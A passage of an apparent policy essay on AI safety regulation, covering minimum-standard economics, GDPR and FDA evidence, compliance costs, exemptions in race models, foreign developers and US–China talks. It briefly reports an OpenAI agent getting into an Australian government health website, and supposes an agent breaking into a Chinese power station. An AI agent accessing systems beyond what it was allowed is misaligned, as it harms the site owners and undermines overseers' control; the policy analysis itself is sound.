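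Leland's warning applies only partly to AI. A plumbers' association that demands ten years of training protects its members' income and may also protect their customers. AI companies that wrote their own safety floor would have the same reason to make it expensive for newcomers, but little reason to protect people who never use their products. The resulting rule could cost a lot to meet and prevent few catastrophes.

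A standard can also make competition fiercer. *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition* (Ronnen, 1991) models firms that first pay to develop a level of quality and then compete on price. Without a standard, one firm sells a good product and the other sells a worse, cheaper one, and the difference between them keeps prices up. A standard forces the second firm to improve its product. The first firm then improves its own to stay ahead, but the products still end up more alike, so the firms compete harder on price. Customers get better products, and Ronnen finds that a well-chosen standard benefits society even when quality affects only the buyer. The case for a standard is stronger for safety products, which also protect other people.

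The effect of a minimum quality standard depends on how firms compete. Valletti (2000), in *Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition*, assumed that firms choose how much to sell instead of what price to charge, and found that a mildly restrictive standard always reduces total welfare. Pezzino studied three firms that compete in this way and found that a standard raised average quality but reduced welfare if all three were domestic. AI developers probably don't fit either quantity or price competition exactly, since they cut prices to win customers but can serve only as many as their computing power allows.

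Ronnen's result is about two firms that both stay in the market, so it doesn't show that a floor attracts more competitors. Fiercer price competition lowers profits and could eventually push a firm out. Competing on price is also different from racing on safety, so a floor could lower prices and leave developers just as eager to release their next model first.

### Europe's data protection law

The European Union began enforcing its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on 25 May 2018. The law limits how companies use personal data and applies to foreign companies that serve Europeans. It allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide revenue.

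Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied the outside vendors that websites use for services such as advertising and counting visitors. They repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular websites through a connection that made them appear to be in France, and recorded each site's vendors. Within a week of the deadline, the average number of vendors per site had fallen from 14.5 to 12.4.

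The sites mostly kept the biggest vendors. Economists often measure concentration by squaring each firm's percentage share of a market and adding the squares, so that a monopoly scores 10,000. This index rose 17% for all vendors, from 146 to 171, and 25% for advertising vendors. When a site that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor dropped one of them, it kept Google 99% of the time.

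By the end of 2018, overall concentration had returned to its earlier level, although advertising was still 6.3% more concentrated. Johnson and colleagues note that regulators issued few fines that year and none in this industry until the end of 2020. Some sites may have gone back to their old vendors once they saw that nobody was enforcing the rule. Vendor use had also been growing for years, which makes the later figures harder to interpret. The study measures how many sites each vendor reached, not how many vendors went out of business.

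Small vendors lost ground because customers dropped them, perhaps thinking a large vendor was less likely to get them into legal trouble. A bank buying an AI model might likewise prefer a developer with a published audit, even if the law doesn't require smaller developers to have one. Exempting small developers saves them the cost of compliance, but it can also leave them without evidence that they are safe.

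*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) found much larger effects on small businesses. The study tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from July 2016 to October 2019. The number of apps available fell by about a third during 2018, and the rate of new releases fell by 47%. In a survey of 650 German app developers, one in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of GDPR, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch one.

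Most of the apps that disappeared had few users, so their loss did little harm by itself, but the drop in new apps mattered more. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year fell almost as much as the total, which suggests that the law stopped good ideas as well as bad ones. Nobody can tell in advance which small developers will succeed, so counting today's major companies won't reveal the rivals that a law has prevented.

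No comparable group of apps was unaffected by the GDPR, and the number of new apps began to fall before the law took effect. Developers may have been preparing for it, or something else may have changed. Janßen and colleagues found a similar fall in new apps in Apple's store, so a change in Google's policy probably doesn't explain that part of the decline. But the Apple figures cover only new apps, so Google's removal of apps from its own store could still explain some of the withdrawals.

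The app study is good evidence that fixed costs drive out tiny producers, but it provides little evidence about whether a sixth or seventh frontier laboratory could afford to comply. One person can write an app in a few weeks, and a few thousand dollars in legal fees may be more than the app will ever earn. Frontier developers spend so much on each model that the same fees would make no difference.

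### American drug regulation

Drug development is closer to frontier AI because a single product can be very expensive to develop. Grabowski and Vernon, in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs* (1977), counted the new drugs that companies introduced in the United States around 1962, when Congress began to require proof that drugs work.

| | 1957–61 | 1962–66 | 1967–71 |
|---|---|---|---|
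| New drugs | 233 | 93 | 76 |
| Companies that introduced at least one | 51 | 34 | 23 |
| Share of innovation from the four most innovative companies | 46% | 55% | 61% |
| Share of innovation from the four largest companies | 24% | 25% | 49% |
| Share of all drug sales of the four largest companies | 27% | 24% | 26% |

By the late 1960s, the four largest companies produced about half of drug innovation but still made only about a quarter of all drug sales. This measure of innovation weights each new drug by its early sales. Large international companies could test and sell a drug abroad while they waited for American approval. A small domestic company would have found this harder.

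Part of the decline in the number of innovators follows from the decline in new drugs. If an industry produces 76 drugs instead of 233, fewer companies will have introduced one, even if none has closed. Some experts attributed the decline in new drugs to researchers having already made the easy discoveries. Grabowski and Vernon compared the United States with Britain, where scientists faced the same shortage of ideas but less demanding rules. The cost of developing a drug rose in both countries but more in the United States, and they estimated that the stricter rules alone had roughly doubled the American cost.

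Thomas (1990), in *Regulation and Firm Size*, also used Britain for comparison and grouped companies by research spending. The FDA's rules caused "devastating reductions in research productivity" at smaller companies. The largest companies lost only a little productivity and apparently came out ahead, because weaker competition increased their sales. This matches the invented example, in which the firms that survive an expensive rule earn more than before.

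Relaxing a rule seems to increase the number of developers. A Cato Institute study of medical devices found that when the FDA moved a type of device from its strictest class to a moderate one, patent filings and applications to the agency tripled compared with other devices. The increase was largest among small firms and those with little experience of regulation. The FDA may have relaxed its rules for devices that were already becoming safer and more promising, so the rule change may not explain the whole increase.

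A strict safety floor doesn't always keep firms out. The effect of a compliance cost depends on the other barriers to entry. The number of American airlines, for example, grew after 1978 because deregulation removed a barrier that was much bigger than the safety rules.

### How large is the cost for a frontier developer?

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average "high-risk" system (such as software that screens job applicants) priced at about €170,000. Checking that the system complied could cost another €3,000 to €7,500, bringing the total to between 5% and 9% of the price. The estimate doesn't cover what a frontier developer now has to do, because legislators added separate duties for general-purpose models after the proposal.

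California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mostly require developers to write, publish and report things, so the main direct costs are staff and legal advice. The hypothetical $20 million a year is probably more than that work would cost. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the cost of training the most expensive models had grown 2.4 times a year since 2016, and that the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027 if the trend continued. A $20 million compliance bill would add 2% to the cost of a $1 billion run, and a company that can raise $1 billion for a model can almost certainly raise another $20 million.

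A conduct floor could cost far more because it can delay a release. If a model would earn $2 billion a year, a three-month delay could cost its developer up to $500 million in sales. Unlike a fixed cost, this cost grows with revenue, so it doesn't weigh more on small firms. But a young company that depends on its next release to attract investors could still run out of money while it waited.

The comparison is different for companies that follow the leaders. In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that training the world's best model is enormously expensive, but training an equally good one six months later is cheap. Each further gain in capability requires a much larger increase in computing power, so a leader pays a great deal for a small advantage. Better algorithms then let others reach the same level with less computing power. Goldstein and Salib cite the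 Chinese developer DeepSeek, which reported spending only $294,000 to train one of its best-known models. That figure excludes the cost of the underlying base model, which DeepSeek put at about $6 million, and neither figure includes earlier research.

A compliance bill of $20 million would be more than three times DeepSeek's reported training cost. Goldstein and Salib argue that followers are the main source of new competition. If they are right, a safety floor that covered followers could remove many more firms than one that covered only the leaders. State laws avoid this problem for now because their threshold is far above the computing power needed to train a model as cheaply as DeepSeek did. However, if training costs already limit the market to a handful of companies, compliance costs will hardly change the number of developers.

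### Do leading companies want rules that exclude rivals?

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains so much influence over its regulator that the rules serve the industry instead of the public. Frazier (2026), in *The AI Frontier Must be Fiercely Competitive*, warns that regulation can build a "moat around incumbents" and gives the drug industry as an example. R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* repeats the policy analyst Adam Thierer's observation that leading AI companies often write regulation themselves. An opinion writer in The Daily Wire accuses Anthropic of using real geopolitical risks to justify rules that would "cement the company's own market dominance".

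Some evidence supports this charge. Anthropic and OpenAI have both asked for binding rules, and the drug studies show that large companies can profit from such rules. A leading developer can also gain from a floor that matches its existing practice, because only its rivals then have to spend more.

But a company that sincerely feared a race would ask for much the same law, so we can't infer its motive from its support alone. The details of its proposal are better evidence. A company that wanted to exclude rivals would favour a low threshold and a slow licence that newcomers must obtain before they can sell anything. Anthropic proposes a high threshold, and Amodei wants the government to have the power to block dangerous models, which could include Anthropic's own. This counts against the simplest version of the charge, though Anthropic may still expect the rules to hurt its competitors more.

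Rules can also favour large companies without anyone intending it. Officials will learn how to test frontier models mostly from the few companies that build them, and may come to treat those companies' methods as the only acceptable ones. A reviewer who has examined a developer's last three models can also examine the fourth more quickly. So even an honest regulator could give established companies faster decisions, which matters a great deal when developers are competing to release models first.

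Frazier would instead encourage more competitors through public data, shared research and public computing power, so that customers can choose safer models. He accepts that having many frontier laboratories may make the worst outcomes more likely, including loss of control and the theft of model weights. Customers have little reason to avoid a model that endangers only strangers, so his argument is stronger for product quality than for the harms safety floors are meant to prevent.

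The usual reply to the charge of regulatory capture is that revenue thresholds exempt small firms. A $500 million threshold does protect a startup with $50 million in revenue, but it does less for a company just above it. A company whose revenue rises from $499 million to $501 million gains $2 million in sales and takes on the full cost of compliance. A company that doubles its revenue every year would pass the threshold too quickly for this to matter much, but a slower-growing one might have a reason to stay below it.

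### What an exemption costs in safety

An exempt developer can compete with less safety than the law requires of everyone else. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model, with the legal minimum added earlier, illustrates how much this could matter. Suppose two teams have full enmity, the law sets a safety floor of 0.5, and the trailing team is exempt.

| Chance of disaster | Leader ahead by 0.1 | Leader ahead by 0.35 |
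|---|---|---|
| No floor | 90% | 65% |
| Floor for both teams | 40% | 15% |
| Floor for the leader only | 60% | 85% |

In the first column, the leader must choose a safety level of at least 0.5. The exempt team can overtake it with a safety level just below 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. The floor still helps, because the exempt team doesn't have to cut its precautions as far as the leader would have cut its own without a law.

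In the second column, the exempt team starts much further behind. It can win only by reducing its safety to just below 0.15, so the chance of disaster is 85%, compared with 65% without a floor. The floor makes the leader lose to the exempt team, even though the leader could have won with more safety. In this model, a floor with an exemption does harm whenever the floor is larger than the leader's advantage but less than twice that advantage.

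This result assumes that a weak team can overtake a much stronger one by dropping its precautions. If skill matters more, a small developer may have no chance of winning whatever it does, and exempting it would be harmless. The result also assumes that the exempt team dislikes losing. In the second column, it would rather let the leader win if enmity were 0.7 or less.

A revenue threshold can miss a laboratory that spends heavily but has little revenue, a gap that Anthropic's proposal would close. A threshold based on training compute doesn't have this gap, but it weakens as algorithms improve. Suppose the computing power needed for a given capability halves every year. A model that needs 4 × 10²⁶ operations today would need only 10²⁶ in two years, and a developer could then train it without crossing the states' threshold. If the model was dangerous enough to regulate today, it would still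 be dangerous then, unless defences had improved.

Governments could reduce the cost of compliance instead of exempting small developers from the rules. A public agency could test every model above a set level of capability and fund the tests with a levy on developers' revenue. A levy of 0.1% would take $500,000 from a company with $500 million in revenue and $65 million from one with $65 billion. Small developers would then face the same safety standard as large ones without paying the same fixed cost, although they would still lose time while the agency tested their models.

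### When a floor works by removing firms

If a floor drives out developers, its success is harder to interpret. In the invented figures near the start, the yearly risk fell from 24% to 12% as ten companies became five, but two thirds of that fall came from the departures. That part is evidence that the number of firms matters. Citing the whole fall as proof that the law had made competition safe would be nearly the opposite of what the figures support.

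Companies that stay in the market may test more carefully because the law requires it or because they face fewer rivals, and studying only those companies wouldn't fully separate these effects. The same problem arises with the drug industry after 1962, because the law raised the standard of evidence at the same time as the number of innovating companies fell.

The best test would be a strict safety floor that is cheap to comply with, so that the number of firms stays the same. Such a floor would also weaken the charge of regulatory capture, since leading companies would gain little from a rule that smaller rivals could easily afford.

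In Armstrong's model, with the figures used earlier, going from nine teams to seven lowers the chance of disaster only from 95% to about 94%. That is a small gain for safety advocates who might welcome a costly floor because it reduces the number of developers.

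## What can a national floor do about foreign developers?

A developer that finds one country's safety floor too expensive can often work in another. The first country's law then affects it only if that country controls something the developer wants. Some foreign developers sell AI there. Others release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, or develop AI only for use in their own country or by its government.

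| Foreign developer | Refusing market access | Fines | Bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sells in the country | Strong if the market is large | Work if the company has assets there or wants to stay | Cut off most ordinary customers |
| Releases an open-weight model | Matters only if it also sells something there | Hard to collect | Affect websites and businesses, but not private copies |
| Develops for home or state use | No effect | No effect | No effect |

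### Companies that sell in the country

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. A developer outside the EU must generally appoint a representative there, who keeps its technical documents and answers the Commission's questions. The American state laws also cover foreign developers. California's SB 53 defines a frontier developer by training compute, not location, and New York's law covers models that operate even partly in the state. A Chinese company that offered New Yorkers a large enough model would have the same duties as an American company of the same size.

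Fining a foreign developer may be difficult, because courts generally refuse to collect another country's fines. Alibaba, whose shares trade in New York, has more to lose from an American penalty than a company with no American assets. If a company has no assets to seize, the government can still threaten to bar it from the market.

The threat of exclusion from a country's market is only as strong as that market is valuable to the developer. Suppose a developer has annual revenue of $20 billion and earns 2% of it in one country. It would pay $20 million for an extra evaluation to avoid losing $400 million a year. But it would not delay a worldwide release by three months, which could cost up to $5 billion. It would more likely release the model elsewhere first, and people in the strict country would still face any cyberattacks that the model made possible.

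Australia may soon test how much a medium-sized market can demand. On 10 November 2026 its government announced plans for compulsory protections covering every frontier AI company that wishes to operate there. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), an analysis by an Australian law firm, lists six duties. Companies would have to:

- keep their models secure throughout development and deployment
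- identify and manage serious risks
- allow independent evaluation
- report incidents rapidly
- publish safety frameworks
- follow updated rules as the technology changes

A new regulator would enforce these duties, which combine a conduct floor with a disclosure floor. Australia had previously relied on voluntary standards. White & Case's *Australian AI Update*, written before the November announcement, forecast legislation early the following year.

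The government also published a review of an incident in which an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health website, including a portal for Medicare statistics. The government called OpenAI's disclosure inadequate and accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. One was to consider a legal deadline for reporting AI agents' misbehaviour. Another was to explore limits on using a company's own report against it, which might encourage companies to report sooner.

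An AI agent can break into an Australian website from a data centre abroad, even if its developer sells nothing in Australia. A law that covers only products on sale could miss such an incident. Australia's plan would also cover a company's development work, but only if the company wants to do business there. As Piper Alderman points out, the government hasn't yet defined a frontier company or a reportable incident, or set the penalties.

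### Open-weight models

In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek, the Chinese developer, to stop processing Italians' data. DeepSeek had told the authority that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. Its app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores that week, but Italians could still download its models and run them on their own computers.

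A government can instead regulate the businesses around an open-weight model, such as the websites that distribute it, the cloud companies that run it and the firms that build products on it. Under the European Commission's guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes the EU from its release, a company that builds the model into a product for Europeans takes on the developer's duties. Such rules influence banks and hospitals, which want to obey the law, but they do little about a criminal, who needs only one copy of the model and can retrain it to remove its refusals.

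Some capable open-weight models also fall below the legal thresholds. DeepSeek's published figures imply that it trained V3, released in December 2024, with about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is roughly a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of the American states'.

### Development for home or state use

No foreign regulator can inspect a military laboratory or a model that its developer never offers abroad. Governments also tend to exempt themselves. The EU's AI Act, for example, doesn't apply to AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

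A country can influence foreign developers mainly by restricting their supply of chips. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Chip controls may slow a developer down, but they don't make it test its models more carefully.

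### How aviation and drug regulators reach abroad

Countries faced a similar problem when foreign airlines began flying into their airports. Under a 1944 treaty, the International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, sets minimum standards that each country enforces on its own airlines. But a country can sign the treaty and then enforce those standards badly.

In 1990 a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel and crashed on Long Island, killing 73 people. Two years later the FAA began assessing whether foreign aviation regulators met international standards. The FAA examines each regulator's laws, staff and inspections rather than individual airlines. If a regulator fails, its country's airlines can keep their existing flights to the United States but can't add new ones. The FAA downgraded Mexico in May 2021 and restored its rating in September 2023, so for more than two years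 Mexican airlines couldn't add American routes while their American competitors could. Mexico's airlines therefore had a commercial reason to want a stricter regulator at home.

An AI version of this system would let a developer sell abroad if its home regulator met a common standard. No such standard exists, and few countries have a regulator that tests frontier models. Relying on another country's regulator also spreads that regulator's mistakes. Before the Lion Air and Ethiopian Airlines crashes, other countries had relied largely on the FAA's certification in accepting the Boeing 737 MAX as safe.

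Drug regulators go further and inspect factories abroad. The FDA can impose a strong penalty by stopping a foreign factory's products at the border, but it has struggled to find out which factories deserve it. In 2008 patients died after receiving heparin, a blood thinner, made with a contaminated ingredient from China. The FDA had never inspected the Chinese plant because its staff had confused it with another one. GAO told Congress in 2019 that the FDA almost always inspected American plants without warning, but often gave foreign plants up to 12 weeks' notice and sometimes used translators supplied by the company under inspection.

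Banning a foreign product can also hurt the country that bans it. In late 2022, FDA inspectors found serious record-keeping problems at an Indian factory that made about half of America's cisplatin, a cancer drug. The factory stopped production, and American hospitals ran short of the drug in 2023. If thousands of American businesses came to depend on one Chinese open-weight model, officials might hesitate to ban it even after it failed a safety test.

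### The leakage argument

Leakage is the movement of activity or market share to developers the floor does not bind. Opponents of a national floor argue that it slows domestic developers and lets foreign rivals gain on them. Politicians then come under pressure to loosen the floor, and the country may lose both its lead and its safety rules.

The harm from leakage depends on the kind of risk. Ordinary accidents rise with the use of a product. In a hypothetical example, domestic developers have 80% of the market and cause 10 accidents for each unit of use, while foreign developers cause 15, so the average is 11. If a floor halves the domestic rate to 5, the domestic share would have to fall from 80% to 40% before the average returned to 11. A small amount of leakage would therefore leave most of the benefit.

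In a race with one winner, a small loss of speed can matter far more. A foreign rival that the law can't reach is like the exempt team in the earlier example, which could overtake a leader bound by the floor. But the leader in that model already uses its whole lead for safety, and real companies may not. If a developer is six months ahead and uses only one of those months for extra testing, a law could require three months of testing and still leave it in front. Whether a developer can meet a national floor and stay ahead then depends on how the delay compares with its lead.

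*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary working paper, models such a race between two states. In each period, each state either deploys a technology or waits to understand it better. A state that deploys can choose a more capable version, which is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. Knowledge grows partly by chance, so the state that is behind may catch up.

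If the states are only moderately hostile, or one is far behind, the weaker state doesn't gamble on a risky version unless it catches up. The race then becomes more dangerous if the leader loses its lead, as opponents of a floor fear. But if the states are very hostile and the weaker one is fairly capable, it will gamble to win while it is behind, and the danger falls when it draws level because it no longer needs to. A floor that costs the leader part of its lead can therefore raise or lower the risk. Similarly, chip controls may reduce risk if they keep a rival far behind, and increase it if they keep a hostile rival just behind.

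Safety research can also backfire, according to the paper. As an invented example, suppose both states avoid a powerful version of a technology because it has a 40% chance of causing a disaster, and use a weaker one with a 10% chance. If research cuts the danger of the powerful version to 20%, a state may deploy it, and the risk doubles from 10% to 20%. Further research that cut that danger to 5% would make everyone safer. The more hostile the states are, the sooner research starts to reduce the overall risk, because hostile states would have deployed the powerful version anyway. Sharing safety methods with a hostile rival may therefore be more sensible than it sounds.

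### How far behind are Chinese developers?

The size of America's lead over China in AI depends on how it is measured. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Those figures come from a website where people vote on chatbots' answers, and the comparison ends in early 2025.

More recent scores show a clearer gap. Artificial Analysis, which combines several tests into one index, gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58 in September 2026. Xiaomi reported a score of 46.3 on the same index for its open-weight MiMo-V2.6-Pro, slightly ahead of two other Chinese open-weight models. The gap of about 12 points suggests that American developers could take on some extra testing without immediately losing first place. However, it can't be converted directly into months of lead, and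 some Chinese companies may have stronger unreleased models.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a very hostile rival in that position would be tempted to cut corners. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and that American efforts to win such a race could provoke it.

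Chinese developers are regulated too. Since August 2023, China's Interim Measures for generative AI have required companies whose publicly available services could influence opinion to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities. Under a 2024 technical standard, a model should refuse at least 95% of the test questions that it ought to refuse. China therefore requires a check before a public chatbot is released, and no American law requires one.

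China's checks mostly cover content: political material, discrimination and violations of people's rights. A model could pass them and still be good at hacking. The measures also exempt AI that a company develops or uses without offering it to the public in mainland China, so they may miss the models that worry other countries most, such as one for a Chinese government agency or one offered only abroad. Chinese rules impose some of the same burden of testing and paperwork on developers as a Western floor would, but they don't ensure the same protection against catastrophe.

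### Would deregulation protect the lead?

The legal scholar Gilad Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. Abiri judges this belief by the goal it is meant to serve, national security, and argues that it depends on three false promises.

Abiri disputes three promised benefits of deregulation. The first is that a burst of speed creates a lasting lead. Abiri thinks AI capabilities spread so quickly that a country would give up lasting safety for an advantage of a few months. The second is faster innovation. Abiri replies that clear rules reduce uncertainty and can attract investment, and cites environmental standards that pushed carmakers towards electric vehicles. The third is greater security. Without rules, Abiri expects more cyberattacks and disinformation soon, wider access to biological weapons later and eventually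 AI systems that nobody can control. If every country believes these promises, all of them deregulate and become less safe.

The claim about innovation is the weakest. Experience with European privacy law and American drug approval suggests that strict rules can discourage new products, especially from small companies. But a frontier developer can bear more compliance cost than an app maker, so Abiri may still be right that a floor would slow frontier developers very little.

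On the other side, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says American laboratories must keep their technological lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people are using in cyberattacks. Even a short lead could be valuable if American companies used it to find and fix weaknesses in their software before attackers had an equally good model. And if AI speeds up its own development, a lead of a few months might grow instead of disappearing.

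The strongest reply to Abiri draws the opposite conclusion from how fast capabilities spread. If foreign developers can match any American model within months, an American floor can only delay a dangerous capability. Americans would bear the burden of that delay and still face the danger soon afterward.

This reply is convincing for risks that come from anyone having a capability, such as help with a biological weapon, but less so for accidents that a developer causes. A rule that made OpenAI isolate its tests would have helped Hugging Face whatever Chinese companies were doing. The reply also doesn't apply to rules against the theft of model weights. Those rules slow the spread of capabilities, so anyone who wants to preserve America's lead should support at least that part of a safety floor.

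### The US–China dialogue

A floor that both the United States and China enforced would greatly reduce leakage. Officials from the two countries first met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI. They talked again in September 2026, just before a summit in Washington (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). At the summit, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

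The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that Bessent expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". That would help prepare for a shared floor, but it wouldn't oblige anyone to use those practices.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. China's state news agency reported only that Xi had called on the two countries to prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control, according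 to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would be or when the governments would negotiate them. VOA reports that Trump has also said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The two leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

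The incident channel is the most concrete result so far. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese power station's computers, Washington could use the channel to explain that the break-in wasn't deliberate. But governments can report only the incidents they know about. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each country would first need to make its major AI companies report serious incidents at home. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to share and assign technical staff to the work.

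The United States is poorly prepared for this because it has no federal law requiring frontier developers to report AI incidents, and reports of the few incidents that SB 53 covers go to a California state agency.

An incident channel also is used only after something has gone wrong. Abiri therefore proposed in the Chinese news outlet Caixin on 24 November that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before releasing a powerful system. Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks a grand bargain or an arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

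### What verification would require

A pact among companies becomes harder to keep as more of them join. A shared floor could involve fewer parties, because if the United States and China each enforced it at home, two governments would have to keep the agreement instead of a dozen developers. But each government would be tempted to ignore violations by its own companies, so each would need a way to check the other.

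*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* observes that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles. Chips and data centres are easier to count than models, and the largest training runs need many thousands of advanced chips and a great deal of electricity. Both countries could therefore declare their large data centres and let inspectors compare the number of chips and their usage records with the declared training runs. This could expose a large secret project, but it wouldn't show whether a model was safe. It would also become less reliable as better algorithms let developers train dangerous models with fewer chips.

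To check safety, the two governments would have to agree on tests and who runs them. Inspectors could test a model inside the developer's building, so its weights never left. They could record a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if the weights do, and later check that the developer had released the same model. A second team could repeat a random sample of the tests, as the engineering colleges did with pollution readings in Gujarat.

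Some tests would be hard to share. A good test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon contains information about building one, and a test of hacking ability may reveal weaknesses in a country's own networks. A neutral third country could hold these tests, if both governments trusted it. Neither government is likely to let the other's inspectors into a military laboratory, so a shared floor would probably have to begin with commercial models.
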